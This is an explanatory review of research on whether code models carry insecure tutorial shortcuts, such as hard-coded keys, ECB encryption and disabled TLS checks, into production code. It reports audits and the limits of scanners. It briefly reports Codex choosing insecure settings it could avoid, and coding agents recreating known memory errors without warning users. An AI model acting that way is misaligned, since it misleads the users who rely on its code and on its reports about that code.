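# Do Code Models Reproduce Tutorial Shortcuts as Production Practice?

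## What tutorial shortcuts are and how generated code is checked for them

Software tutorials, reference documentation and question-and-answer forums teach with small programs that readers can copy and run. To keep these programs short, writers often leave out security. For example, they put a password in the source code, use an outdated cipher, or turn off a check that would otherwise stop the program with an error. A *tutorial shortcut* is a simplification like these that is acceptable in a teaching example but unsafe in deployed software. Language models learned much of their programming from the same public material, so they may carry these shortcuts into software meant for real use. Finding out whether they do requires counting flawed programs, and the counts depend heavily on the method used.

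### Three shortcuts and their production forms

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, that gives each type of software weakness a number. One entry covers the hard-coded credential, a working password, key or token written in source code:

```python
client = PaymentClient(api_key="pk_7f3a91c04e")            # demo
client = PaymentClient(api_key=os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"])  # production
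```

Anyone who can read the source can read the key in the demo line. The production line reads the key at run time from an environment variable, a named value stored outside the program. Compiling the code does not hide a hard-coded key. MITRE's *CWE-798* shows how `javap`, a standard Java tool, prints the passwords inside a compiled class. Every installation also shares the hard-coded key, so one leak exposes all of them, and the owner cannot change the key without patching the program. CWE-259 (hard-coded password) and CWE-321 (hard-coded cryptographic key) are narrower entries under CWE-798.

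Weak cryptography is harder to spot, because the two lines look almost the same:

```java
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES");                // demo
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding");  // production
```

AES is a sound cipher that encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and a *mode* determines how it handles longer messages. If the programmer names no mode, Java defaults to ECB, which encrypts each block separately. Identical blocks of text then produce identical blocks of ciphertext, so patterns in the message survive encryption. This weakness is classified as CWE-327. The GCM mode instead mixes a nonce, a number used only once, into each message and also detects tampering. The equivalent shortcut for passwords is to use `hashlib.md5(password)` instead of a deliberately slow function such as Argon2 or bcrypt. MITRE's *CWE-327* lists MD5, SHA-1 and DES among older algorithms that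 attackers can now break in days or hours. Related entries cover weak hashes (CWE-328) and password hashes that take too little computation (CWE-916).

The last pair concerns a disabled check:

```python
requests.get(url, verify=False)  # demo
requests.get(url)                # production
```

When a program connects over TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. With `verify=False`, the program accepts any certificate, so an attacker between the two machines can pose as the server and read or alter the traffic. MITRE catalogs this weakness as *CWE-295* and lists the case of a router that downloaded firmware updates with `curl -k`, the command-line equivalent of `verify=False`, which let an attacker supply malicious firmware. The safe line is shorter because the library verifies certificates by default, so a programmer has to add the shortcut,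 typically to get past a certificate error. GitHub's *Request without certificate validation*, the documentation for a rule in the code scanner CodeQL, marks the demo line as unsafe, and OpenStack's *Validate certificates on HTTPS connections to avoid man-in-the-middle attacks* labels nearly the same line "Incorrect".

### Placeholders and working keys

Many examples contain a placeholder such as `YOUR_API_KEY` where a real key would go. A scanner that searches for text assigned to a variable named `api_key` or `password` will often match the placeholder, so an audit can report it as an exposed credential even though it leaks nothing. *Hard-coded Credentials*, a teaching page on the weakness, advises programmers to make placeholders obvious with names like "SampleToken", which helps human reviewers more than pattern-matching scanners.

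Placeholders still carry some risk because they show the user to paste the real key into the source file. Some placeholders also work as keys. A payment service rejects `YOUR_API_KEY` on the first call, but an encryption function accepts any string of the right length. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) found forum snippets that used keys such as "MyDifficultPassw", which has exactly the sixteen characters AES-128 requires. A program shipped with that key runs normally but does not protect its data from anyone who has read the post. Any count of hard-coded credentials therefore needs to separate live secrets, placeholders that don't work, and placeholders that work as secrets.

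### How a model learns to write code

In *pretraining*, a code model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) across a very large body of text and code. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the collections that developers have used. The Stack holds about six terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. The Pile includes 95 gigabytes from the code-hosting site GitHub and 32 gigabytes from Stack Exchange, the family of forums that includes Stack Overflow. The model learns to favour whatever usually comes next, whether or not it is safe, and the same corpus can contain `verify=False` both in a working demo and in a page that warns against it. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on instructions, human preferences or test results, which shapes what it writes by default. Much of this training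 has aimed at code that works. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark when Ji and colleagues wrote, consists of 164 programming problems and scores only correctness. Such a test gives the demo line and the production line in each pair above the same score, because both run.

### From a prompt to a pass rate

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model disables certificate checks. The auditor writes a prompt, perhaps "write a Python function that fetches an account balance from an internal HTTPS service", and collects ten answers, because a model's output varies from run to run. The auditor then uses *static analysis*, which searches the code for known bad patterns without running it, with a common tool such as Bandit, Semgrep or CodeQL. If the tool flags three of the ten answers, the *security pass rate* is 70%. A full audit repeats this for dozens or hundreds of prompts and averages the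 pass rates.

Each step can go wrong. One of the three flagged samples might be a test script that talks only to the programmer's own machine, which makes the flag a false positive. One of the seven clean samples might read the setting from a configuration file in which someone has written `false`, and a rule that looks for the literal text `verify=False` will miss it. In general, if a share *p* of the samples really is flawed, the tool catches a fraction *r* of those (its recall), and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the sound ones, then

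measured pass rate = 1 − [*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)].

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) gives values for these terms. The study used 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had produced for 108 tasks. Each task targeted one CWE entry, and the prompting method had the model criticise and revise its own answer. Reviewers read every sample and judged 61% free of the targeted flaw. Semgrep passed almost the same share, 60%, but only because its errors cancelled out. Its recall was 0.54 and about half of its flags were wrong, which implies that it missed roughly 200 flawed samples and flagged roughly 200 sound ones. CodeQL raised fewer false alarms but caught only 34% of the flawed samples. It passed 80% of all samples, so an auditor using CodeQL alone would have reported about half the rate of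 flawed code that the reviewers found.

Other checks have similar problems. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), three static analysers each missed flaws in 12 to 19 of 44 samples. Language models used as judges had a false positive rate near 50%.

The choice of tasks can change the result more than the choice of tool. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran one recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, on three sets of Python tasks. They compared the flags from Semgrep and Bandit with a separate security test for each set: unit tests for SecEvalPlus, live attacks on the running program for BaxBench, and, for RiskyPy, a language-model judge that they checked against human labels. The figures below cover only programs that worked as required.

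| Task set | Basis of selection | Programs with no flag | Programs secure by the separate test | Insecure programs that the tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Common weaknesses, many without a telltale pattern | 96.5% | 38.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | Web back ends open to real attacks | 65.7% | 59.0% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | Tasks where a tool had flagged another model's solution | 10.4% | 54.5% | 93.8% |

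The scanners pass nearly all of a model's programs on one set and almost none of the same model's programs on another. In the separate tests, the results differ much less between sets, and the sets rank in a different order. RiskyPy's scanner figure is low because the set includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had already flagged a strong model's answer. The tools caught most of the insecure programs there, but they flagged secure programs at almost the same rate, so a flag was very little help in telling the two apart. BaxBench's specification requires the server to accept connections on all network addresses, and Semgrep has a rule against this, so it penalises programs for following the instructions.

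Prompts chosen to provoke flaws also raise the measured flaw rate. Ji and colleagues gave the early-2024 versions of five models 67 prompts for C programs, all designed to elicit common weaknesses. One prompt asks for a function that copies bytes into a buffer and includes the phrase "there is plenty of room", which encourages the model to skip the length check. A formal checker, a program that searches systematically for inputs that break the code, found a bug in about 48% of the snippets. Ji and colleagues call this a rough upper bound because ordinary requests are less likely to provoke flaws. The pass rate depends heavily on how an auditor treats code that the checker could not assess. Only about 30% of the snippets passed verification, and those that neither passed nor had a detected bug failed to compile or produced some other error. The pass rate is 52% if the auditor counts every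 snippet without a detected bug as secure, and 30% if the auditor requires proof.

Human review is the usual remedy, and it works better on narrow questions. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers whether each of 50 RiskyPy programs was secure overall. The engineers agreed on only 33, and one passed 30 programs while the other passed 17. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers only had to decide whether one named weakness was present, and they agreed almost completely (Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

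That favours audits of tutorial shortcuts, which check particular lines of code. Many of the flaws that scanners miss are logic errors spread across a program, whereas `verify=False` or a quoted password is visible on a single line. MITRE's entries rate automated source code analysis as highly effective for hard-coded credentials and weak algorithms, but only partly effective for certificate validation. The recall figures above therefore probably understate how well scanners detect the plainest shortcuts. False positives are the larger worry for these shortcuts. For example, a scanner may flag a placeholder, or MD5 used to name a cache file rather than to protect a password.

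### What people copied before models did

Programmers were copying insecure examples long before they had code models. To measure how often, Fischer and colleagues collected every Android-related snippet on Stack Overflow that used a security library. Reviewers labelled 1,360 distinct snippets from answers by hand, and a classifier trained on those labels rated about 30% of the full set of 3,834 insecure. The researchers then searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for code that matched the snippets in structure, constants and method names. They found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps and at least one insecure snippet in 196,403 apps.

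The totals hide large differences between types of code:

| Type of code | Insecure snippets among labelled answers | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS connections | 277 of 431 | 183,268 | 441 |
| Symmetric encryption | 159 of 189 | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 29 of 30 | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Public-key cryptography | 13 of 59 | 114 | 698 |
| Hashing | 14 of 392 | 14 | 4,012 |

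Copied hashing code was almost always secure, while copied TLS code almost never was. The quality of the available answers explains part of this difference, as the hashing and TLS rows suggest, but not all of it. Most of the labelled encryption snippets were insecure, yet nearly as many apps contained a secure snippet as an insecure one. The hashing result is also partly due to a lenient standard, because the reviewers accepted SHA-1, which MITRE now lists as broken.

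One snippet, an empty `TrustManager`, dominates the TLS row. A `TrustManager` is a Java object that should inspect certificates, but this version does nothing, which makes it the Android counterpart of `verify=False`. It appeared in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941. Nearly all the apps with insecure TLS code matched a snippet that someone had posted in a question, while 22,040 matched one from an answer. The empty `TrustManager` spread despite comments warning of the danger, and snippets with such warnings appeared in more apps than snippets without them.

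Fischer and colleagues recognised this TLS snippet by its method names alone, because empty methods have no structure to compare. Two programmers who both want to suppress a certificate error could easily write the same empty methods independently. The researchers concede that their matches do not fully prove that the code came from Stack Overflow, but they think it very likely, partly because snippets with more views appeared in more apps. The tiny number of secure TLS snippets is also misleading, because an app that leaves the default verification alone has no snippet to find, so the safest apps are missing from the comparison.

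Shortcuts in the source material are easier to see in encryption, because a programmer has to write some code to encrypt anything. Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) read 400 Stack Overflow posts about symmetric encryption in Java and found a security violation in 82% of them. Their study, *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, also put forum questions to ChatGPT. The most common violations in the posts were risky modes (ECB and CBC, though Fischer and colleagues had accepted CBC in some settings), followed by hard-coded keys. The sample leaned towards recent and popular posts, but a search of all 3,426 posts on the topic found violations in 92%. GCM and 256-bit keys have become more common in the posts in recent years, so the examples available to a model depend partly on the date of its training data.

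## The view that models copy the habits of public code

The simplest explanation for tutorial shortcuts in generated code is that the model learned them from code people wrote. A model trained to continue public code will tend to reproduce its shortcuts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex. Codex was a GPT model further trained on code, and its descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The researchers wrote that Codex can pick up "bad habits" from its training data.

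Chen and colleagues had reason to expect Codex to copy the habits of public code. In May 2020 they collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, then removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines. This left 159 gigabytes, and none of the filters concerned security. Codex mostly learns these habits as patterns, such as which cipher mode usually follows a particular library call, and seldom as stored passages. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 0.1% of Codex's outputs appeared to match training code, and those matches were common expressions that recur throughout the data.

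### The Codex test of cryptographic settings

To examine these bad habits, the team asked Codex models of several sizes for code that creates RSA keys or sets up AES encryption. RSA is a public-key method whose strength depends on key length. They used five prompts across different libraries, collected about 30,000 samples and removed some that they expected to crash. They counted a sample as clearly insecure if it made an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or used AES in ECB mode. They chose these criteria because cryptographers agree that both are mistakes and a program can check for them. Codex models of all sizes often made these mistakes. The count probably understates the problem, since code that avoids both errors can still contain others.

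Larger Codex models did not reliably produce safer settings, over a tenfold range in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although they solved clearly more programming problems. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of an alignment issue. They call a model misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. They traced the problem to the training objective, which rewards a model for matching its training data, whether or not the result helps anyone.

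The cryptography test alone does not establish that diagnosis. Some samples avoided both mistakes, so the models could write better settings, but nobody checked whether they could tell when a user wanted better settings. The main support for the diagnosis came from a separate experiment on ordinary bugs, in which the researchers placed three solved examples before each of 158 programming problems. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Even in this experiment, the researchers assumed, rather than tested, that a model could easily learn to recognise the instruction. They predicted that insecure code would likewise lead to more insecure code.

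Chen and colleagues covered only five prompts and two mistakes, and they called for a larger study. The first large audit followed within months, and later ones include *Broken by Default* (2026), which gave 500 prompts to seven models.

### Copilot and the code around the cursor

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 scenarios, each a short, unfinished program that a naive completion could make vulnerable to a particular weakness. They asked GitHub Copilot, then in a technical preview, for up to 25 completions of each, and discarded duplicates and code that would not compile. They then checked each remaining program for that weakness, either with CodeQL or by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable. The rate was 44% in the 54 scenarios that covered weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, 37% in 17 variations on a single database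 task, and 28% in 18 hardware designs.

These rates apply to situations the researchers chose because they invite mistakes. But the researchers marked leniently, counting a completion as safe if it stopped before the dangerous step.

The scenarios closest to tutorial shortcuts appear below, along with part of the database experiment, which was about SQL injection. In that attack, someone types database commands into an input field and the program runs them.

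| Weakness | What the prompt contained | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials | A request to check whether a web user is a moderator | 11 of 22 |
| Hard-coded credentials | The same request, with database credentials already loaded from environment variables | 1 of 22 |
| Hard-coded credentials | A request to connect to a database | 11 of 21 |
| Weak password storage | A request to register a user and hash the password | 18 of 20 |
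| Weak password storage | A similar request, with the `bcrypt` library already imported | 5 of 21 |
| SQL injection | A request to remove an email address from a database | 6 of 25 |
| SQL injection | The same request, below a safe database function | 0 of 18 |
| SQL injection | The same request, below an unsafe database function | 17 of 18 |

Because the researchers kept only distinct suggestions, 11 of 22 does not mean a user had an even chance of receiving a hard-coded password. The differences within each group are more informative. A few lines of surrounding code took Copilot from almost never writing an injectable query to almost always writing one, as Chen and colleagues had predicted.

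Pearce and colleagues explained the drop from 11 vulnerable suggestions to 1 by proposing that good practice tends to appear alongside other good practice in public code. A simpler explanation is that the second prompt had already put the credentials into variables, so Copilot only needed to use them. Another of their results favours this explanation. When they changed the database task so that the connection details came from environment variables, 8 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 6 of 25 before. If good practice in the prompt led to good practice in general, that number should have fallen. Copilot seems to have followed the specific pattern in the prompt, although samples this small could hide a modest general effect.

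Comments that mentioned security did not help either. Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable in 10 of 25 cases when the comment included the words "in a secure manner", and in 12 of 25 when it noted that someone had fixed an SQL injection flaw. Chance could account for both increases, but there is no sign that Copilot treated the words as an instruction rather than as more text to continue.

The password results suggest how old habits survive. Copilot often used MD5 or a single round of SHA-256, and Pearce and colleagues pointed out that programmers once considered each of these acceptable. Unmaintained repositories still contain them, so a model that imitates all public code lags behind current advice. The researchers offered this link between public code and Copilot's output as a theory, and they knew of no measurement of how common each weakness was on GitHub or in Copilot's training data.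 A proper check would compare each weakness's rate in the training data with its rate in the output.

Both studies tested older models that completed code and had none of the extensive post-training that later assistants received. By October 2026, the link between skill and security looked quite different. Across thirteen models in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), those that solved more hard programming problems tended to produce fewer security issues per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.97). That does not contradict the Codex result, because these models came from different developers and differed in data and post-training as well as in size. Models also still hard-code credentials. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), hard-coded credentials were the second most common weakness in generated Java code. They often appeared where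 a program opened a connection to an SQL database, as they had in Copilot's code in 2021.

### Public code as a mixture of sources

The copying view becomes precise if one treats the training data as a mixture of source types, such as tutorials, forum answers and finished applications. A model that predicts this data well must, in effect, estimate which type of source the prompt resembles and then continue as that source would. The chance of a shortcut is then a weighted average:

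P(shortcut | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(shortcut | source)

The sum is over all source types. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tutorials make up 20% of a corpus and 80% of them hard-code the key, while applications make up the other 80% and 10% of them hard-code it. With no information about the source, the chance of a hard-coded key is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%.

A prompt's wording changes the relative weight a model gives to tutorials and applications. If the wording is four times as likely to occur in a tutorial as in an application, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a tutorial by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. Wording that is four times as likely to occur in an application divides those odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:16.

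| Prompt | Weight on tutorials | Weight on applications | Chance of a hard-coded key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no clue | 20% | 80% | 24% |
| Four times likelier in a tutorial | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Four times likelier in an application | 6% | 94% | 14% |

The same model, with the same knowledge, hard-codes the key about three times as often after one prompt as after the other.

This arithmetic also explains the Codex paper's two results on model size. A larger model predicts the data more accurately, which brings it closer to 24% rather than zero, so size alone is no reason to expect safer cryptography. A larger model should also be better at inferring from the prompt what kind of code it is continuing, so its output after good examples should differ more from its output after bad ones, as it did in the experiment with buggy examples.

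A third of the hard-coded keys in the first row come from applications, whose authors took the shortcut themselves. Deleting every tutorial from the corpus would lower the rate only to 10%, and no prompt could push it lower unless the data also contained a more careful type of source. Removing tutorials would therefore help less than it sounds, although only experiments that change the training data can show how real models respond.

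The formula leaves out at least two things. One is how a model turns probabilities into text. Developers usually set a *temperature*, and values below 1 favour the likelier option, so common habits become more common and rare ones rarer. For a single choice between a safe and an unsafe line, a temperature of 0.5 would turn a 24% chance of the unsafe line into about 9%, but a 60% chance into 69%. Generated code shows this kind of narrowing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which model-written code varied less than the code in the model's training set. Changing the temperature or the prompt did not eliminate the narrowing, and it was stronger in models trained on human feedback.

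As that last finding suggests, this view also omits post-training, which rewards some continuations over others. An assistant's output therefore need not match any weighted average of its sources. Such an average describes a pretrained model fairly well, but it only partly describes a modern assistant.

### A test with Slack and Stripe

If models average over everything people have written about a product, the vendor's own documentation should carry limited weight. A small test from December 2024 by Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, a scanner for leaked credentials, is relevant here. In separate requests, Leon (2024), in *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, asked a group of popular models (ten according to the post's summary, nine according to its main text) to send a message to the #General channel with Slack's Python library and to make a $1 charge with Stripe's.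 Slack's documentation recommended environment variables, while Stripe's recommended writing the key into the code.

Leon used the models' chat functions without changing their settings. Most of the models wrote insecure code, and the newest and most advanced ones did best. The models usually hard-coded keys for both Slack and Stripe. Neither request supplied a key, so these were almost certainly placeholders or made-up values, and the test itself leaked no real keys.

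A model that reproduced each vendor's official example would have hard-coded the Stripe key and read the Slack key from the environment. The Stripe result fits this pattern, but the Slack result does not. Most of the models seem instead to have applied one general habit to both. On the copying view, that habit comes from the much larger body of blog posts, forum answers and repositories in which people paste a token into a script. Better documentation from one vendor would then do little to change the output. Alternatively, the models may have answered a short request for a small task with a short demonstration, whatever the training data contained about Slack.

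Leon then gave the same two requests to GPT-4o through GitHub Copilot in the code editor VS Code. GPT-4o hard-coded the credentials in the chat window but used environment variables in the edit view, where the request applied to an open Python file. Leon intercepted the traffic to find out why, and found that neither system prompt (the hidden instructions that the editor sends with a request) mentioned security. A filter in the chat service labeled the insecure answer "Hardcoded Credentials", but the editor only displayed a small note reading "1 vulnerability" and left the code unchanged.

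The training data alone cannot explain this difference, because the model was the same in both windows. The mixture in that data is consistent with the difference, since a source file that is already open looks more like part of an application, while a chat question looks more like the start of a tutorial. But this explanation was proposed after the difference was observed, and Leon does not report how many times each request was run. Because output varies from run to run, the difference might not appear again if the requests were repeated.

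The test used only two prompts in one language. Truffle Security has a commercial interest in the result, and it ends the post by predicting that hard-coded secrets will become more common and reminding readers that TruffleHog detects them. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. Since the most advanced models already did best in 2024, the result is weak evidence about current ones.

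Leon (2025) returned to the question two months later, asking why so many different models hard-coded keys. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* describes a scan of the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The scan covered 400 terabytes and 2.67 billion pages, and found 11,908 different secrets that still worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. One key appeared 57,029 times.

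This shows that models have had ample opportunity to learn the habit, but it gives little evidence of how much they learned from it. Despite the title, Leon scanned the public archive, not DeepSeek's own training set. Many of the keys were also in the HTML and JavaScript of live websites, which differ greatly from a Python script for Slack. Leon's better point is that training does not distinguish working keys from expired or invented ones, which the scan left out. Models therefore learn the same pattern from harmless tutorial examples as from real leaks, and the harmless examples are far more common. Leon also concedes that fine-tuning, alignment and prompts shape the output.

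Public code keeps gaining new examples of these shortcuts, and future models may well train on them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) notes that popular setup guides for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a recent standard for connecting models to outside tools, often tell users to put keys directly into configuration files. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

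### Why different models fail alike

Leon's question includes the argument that if models from competing companies make the same mistakes, the cause is probably something the companies have in common, and they all train on public code. Ghanem (2026) makes this argument at greater length about security flaws in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, citing a formal analysis by Tihanyi and colleagues of about 331,000 C programs from nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made similar kinds of errors at similar rates. Ghanem concludes that the errors follow patterns in the training data, so models trained on similar data share them.

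Studies of ordinary bugs have found the same tendency. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), by Nogueira and colleagues, compared programs from twelve models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. According to Ghanem, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures had been independent.

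Outside programming, Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. A supporter of the copying view can argue that better models converge because they all fit the same data more closely.

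The weakness of the argument is that companies share more than data. They train models toward similar goals, and researchers who compare models give them identical prompts. A simple calculation shows how much the prompts alone can do. Let *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) be the chances that two models take a shortcut on task *x*. If the models make their choices separately, the average chance that both take it is

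E[*a* × *b*] = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

Ghanem uses the same equation for a model that writes code and another that checks it. The covariance is positive whenever the tasks that make one model more likely to fail do the same for the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each model hard-codes a key 40% of the time on half the tasks in an audit and 8% of the time on the other half. Each model then hard-codes a key in 24% of cases. If their failures were independent, both would do so in 5.8% of cases, but the actual rate is 8.3%. The rate is higher because the same tasks make the mistake more likely for both models, and it would be higher even if their training data had nothing in common.

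An experiment with coding agents (models that can run tools and revise their own work) fits this reply better than the copying view. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 test in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. They ran 48 programs, written by five agent systems in Python, Rust and Pascal, on a million random inputs each. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the failures came from the same error, which was computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

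The error appeared in all three languages. Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. A misunderstanding of the task explains this more easily than a copied snippet does, though the models could also have absorbed the misunderstanding from shared data. The human programmers of 1986 had also failed on the same inputs, and they had no training corpus in common beyond their education. All of this evidence concerns geometry, however, and a model can hard-code a password without misunderstanding the task.

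Prompts can also link errors within a single model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. No such groups appeared when answers were drawn independently, but they did appear when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Training goals are harder to rule out as a cause of shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It lists overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but has no way to choose between them.

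Models could produce the same tutorial shortcuts for reasons other than shared training data. Post-training has often rewarded code that runs, and a script with a placeholder key runs as soon as the user fills in the key. In the Truffle Security test, every model also received the same two short requests, neither of which mentioned deployment. Agreement between the models is therefore compatible with copied habits, but it would also arise if each model independently produced the shortest working answer. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that changes the training data but keeps the prompts and training objective the same.

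## The view that models know better and write what they are asked for

Researchers can also investigate why models take tutorial shortcuts by keeping the model fixed and changing the request. If a model hard-codes a key after a plain request but reads it from the environment when asked for secure code, it has learned the secure pattern. On this view, it leaves that pattern out unless the request calls for it.

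On this view, models know the secure pattern, meaning only that they can recognise or write it in some setting. The wording of the request then largely determines whether the pattern appears in the code. These two claims need separate evidence, because a model might spot every hard-coded password it is shown and still write one when a user asks for secure code.

### Code that carries its own warning

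Some generated programs contain a shortcut next to a comment that warns against it. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) of Carleton University gave 81 requests for Python programs to each of seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini. One of the programs included the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Others contained a line like this:

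```python
app.run(debug=True)  # Set debug=False for production
```

The line starts a web application built with Flask, a Python framework. In debug mode, an error opens an interactive console in the browser. The console helps a developer find the fault, but on a public server it can let an attacker run code. The safe version differs by one word, which appears in the comment. Morkonda and colleagues take such comments as a sign that the models prioritize working code over security.

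They do not report how many programs carried a warning, so the comments show only that this happens. The shortcuts were common. In the 567 programs, CodeQL flagged debug mode about 260 times and found 82 hard-coded credentials. Many of these credentials were the secret key that a Flask application uses to sign its session cookies, which anyone who has the key can forge.

One tool, Amazon's CodeWhisperer, never switched on debug mode. CodeQL also found no hard-coded credentials in its code, compared with between 6 and 24 for each of the other six tools. Morkonda and colleagues think Amazon probably designed CodeWhisperer to avoid debug mode. If so, a tool's developer can change this default even though many Flask tutorials switch debug mode on.

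The paper appeared in May 2026, but the tools date from 2024. CodeQL could not detect six of the twelve weaknesses studied, so the researchers used GPT-4o to look for those. GPT-4o, which was sometimes checking its own code, identified 436 of the 995 reported flaws, including all the password storage flaws. The counts for debug mode and hard-coded credentials do not depend on GPT-4o.

Warning comments are weaker evidence that a model knows better than they seem, because tutorials contain them too. An author who writes `debug=True` in a lesson often adds a note about production, and a model that merely continues tutorials would reproduce both. The prompt can also elicit warnings. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote comments about possible vulnerabilities only when the prompt mentioned security. Some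 of these comments advised against a password hard-coded in the same program. The Carleton prompts came from the same collection but seldom mentioned security, so the later tools apparently added some warnings without such a cue.

A missing warning is also weak evidence that a model doesn't know about a flaw. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked five recent coding agents to fill a gap in a real C or C++ project, at a point where a careless answer would recreate a known memory error. When the agents recreated the error, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in its final message in 12% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 6%, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 never did. The researchers then asked three of the agents whether the code they had just written contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra named the exact error in 76% of cases,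 GLM 5.3 in 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%.

### Asking for secure code

If the knowledge is there, a request for security should bring it out. Tony and colleagues tested several ways of asking, using 150 short task descriptions and three OpenAI models. Their baseline prompt was "Generate Python code for the following", followed by the task. They changed it in these ways:

- A general request adds the word "secure". A slightly longer version asks the model to prevent the top weaknesses in the CWE catalogue.
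- A request that names the weakness lists protections against the flaw that the task invites. If the task handles user input, for example, the prompt asks the model to validate and filter all inputs.
- *Recursive criticism and improvement* takes three requests. The model first writes a program. It then receives the program back with an instruction to find security problems in it. Finally, it receives both the program and its own criticism, and rewrites the program.

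The researchers also asked the model to reason step by step and to act as a software security expert. They collected one answer per task and scanned the code with Bandit. The table gives the results for a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Prompt | Hard-coded passwords | Flask debug mode | Predictable random numbers | Average lines per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21 | 54 | 13 | 17 |
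| "Secure" | 22 | 48 | 4 | 22 |
| Top CWE weaknesses | 18 | 22 | 0 | 27 |
| Protections for the task's weakness | 29 | 26 | 6 | 28 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 26 | 3 | 22 |
| Security expert | 23 | 42 | 11 | 19 |
| Criticism and improvement | 5 | 3 | 0 | 40 |

Mentioning the CWE catalogue more than halved the number of programs in debug mode and eliminated the predictable random numbers, but it barely changed the number of hard-coded passwords. The amount of work each fix takes may explain the difference. Turning off debug mode means changing one word, and Python's secure random number generator is a near drop-in replacement for the ordinary one. Removing a hard-coded password means getting it from somewhere else, and a short task description doesn't specify where the user keeps secrets. A model may therefore write one in so that the program runs at once. Some of the flagged passwords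 may also have been harmless placeholders.

The prompts that listed protections covered only the weakness each task targeted, so a task about file paths came with advice about file paths. The programs written from these prompts were also longer, which gave hard-coded passwords more places to appear. The 29 passwords in those programs therefore do not mean that telling a model to avoid hard-coded passwords produces more of them.

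Criticism and improvement was the only method that removed most of the hard-coded passwords. It also worked best on GPT-4's C code. The number of passwords fell only from 24 to 15 with GPT-3.5 and rose from 10 to 11 with GPT-3, so the method seems to need a model that can criticise code well.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and later work makes the method look less complete. Firouzi and Ghafari used the same kind of prompts with GPT-4o, and reviewers still found the targeted flaw in 39% of the code samples. Their measure was stricter than that of Tony and colleagues, who relied on a scanner and checked only a sample of its results by hand.

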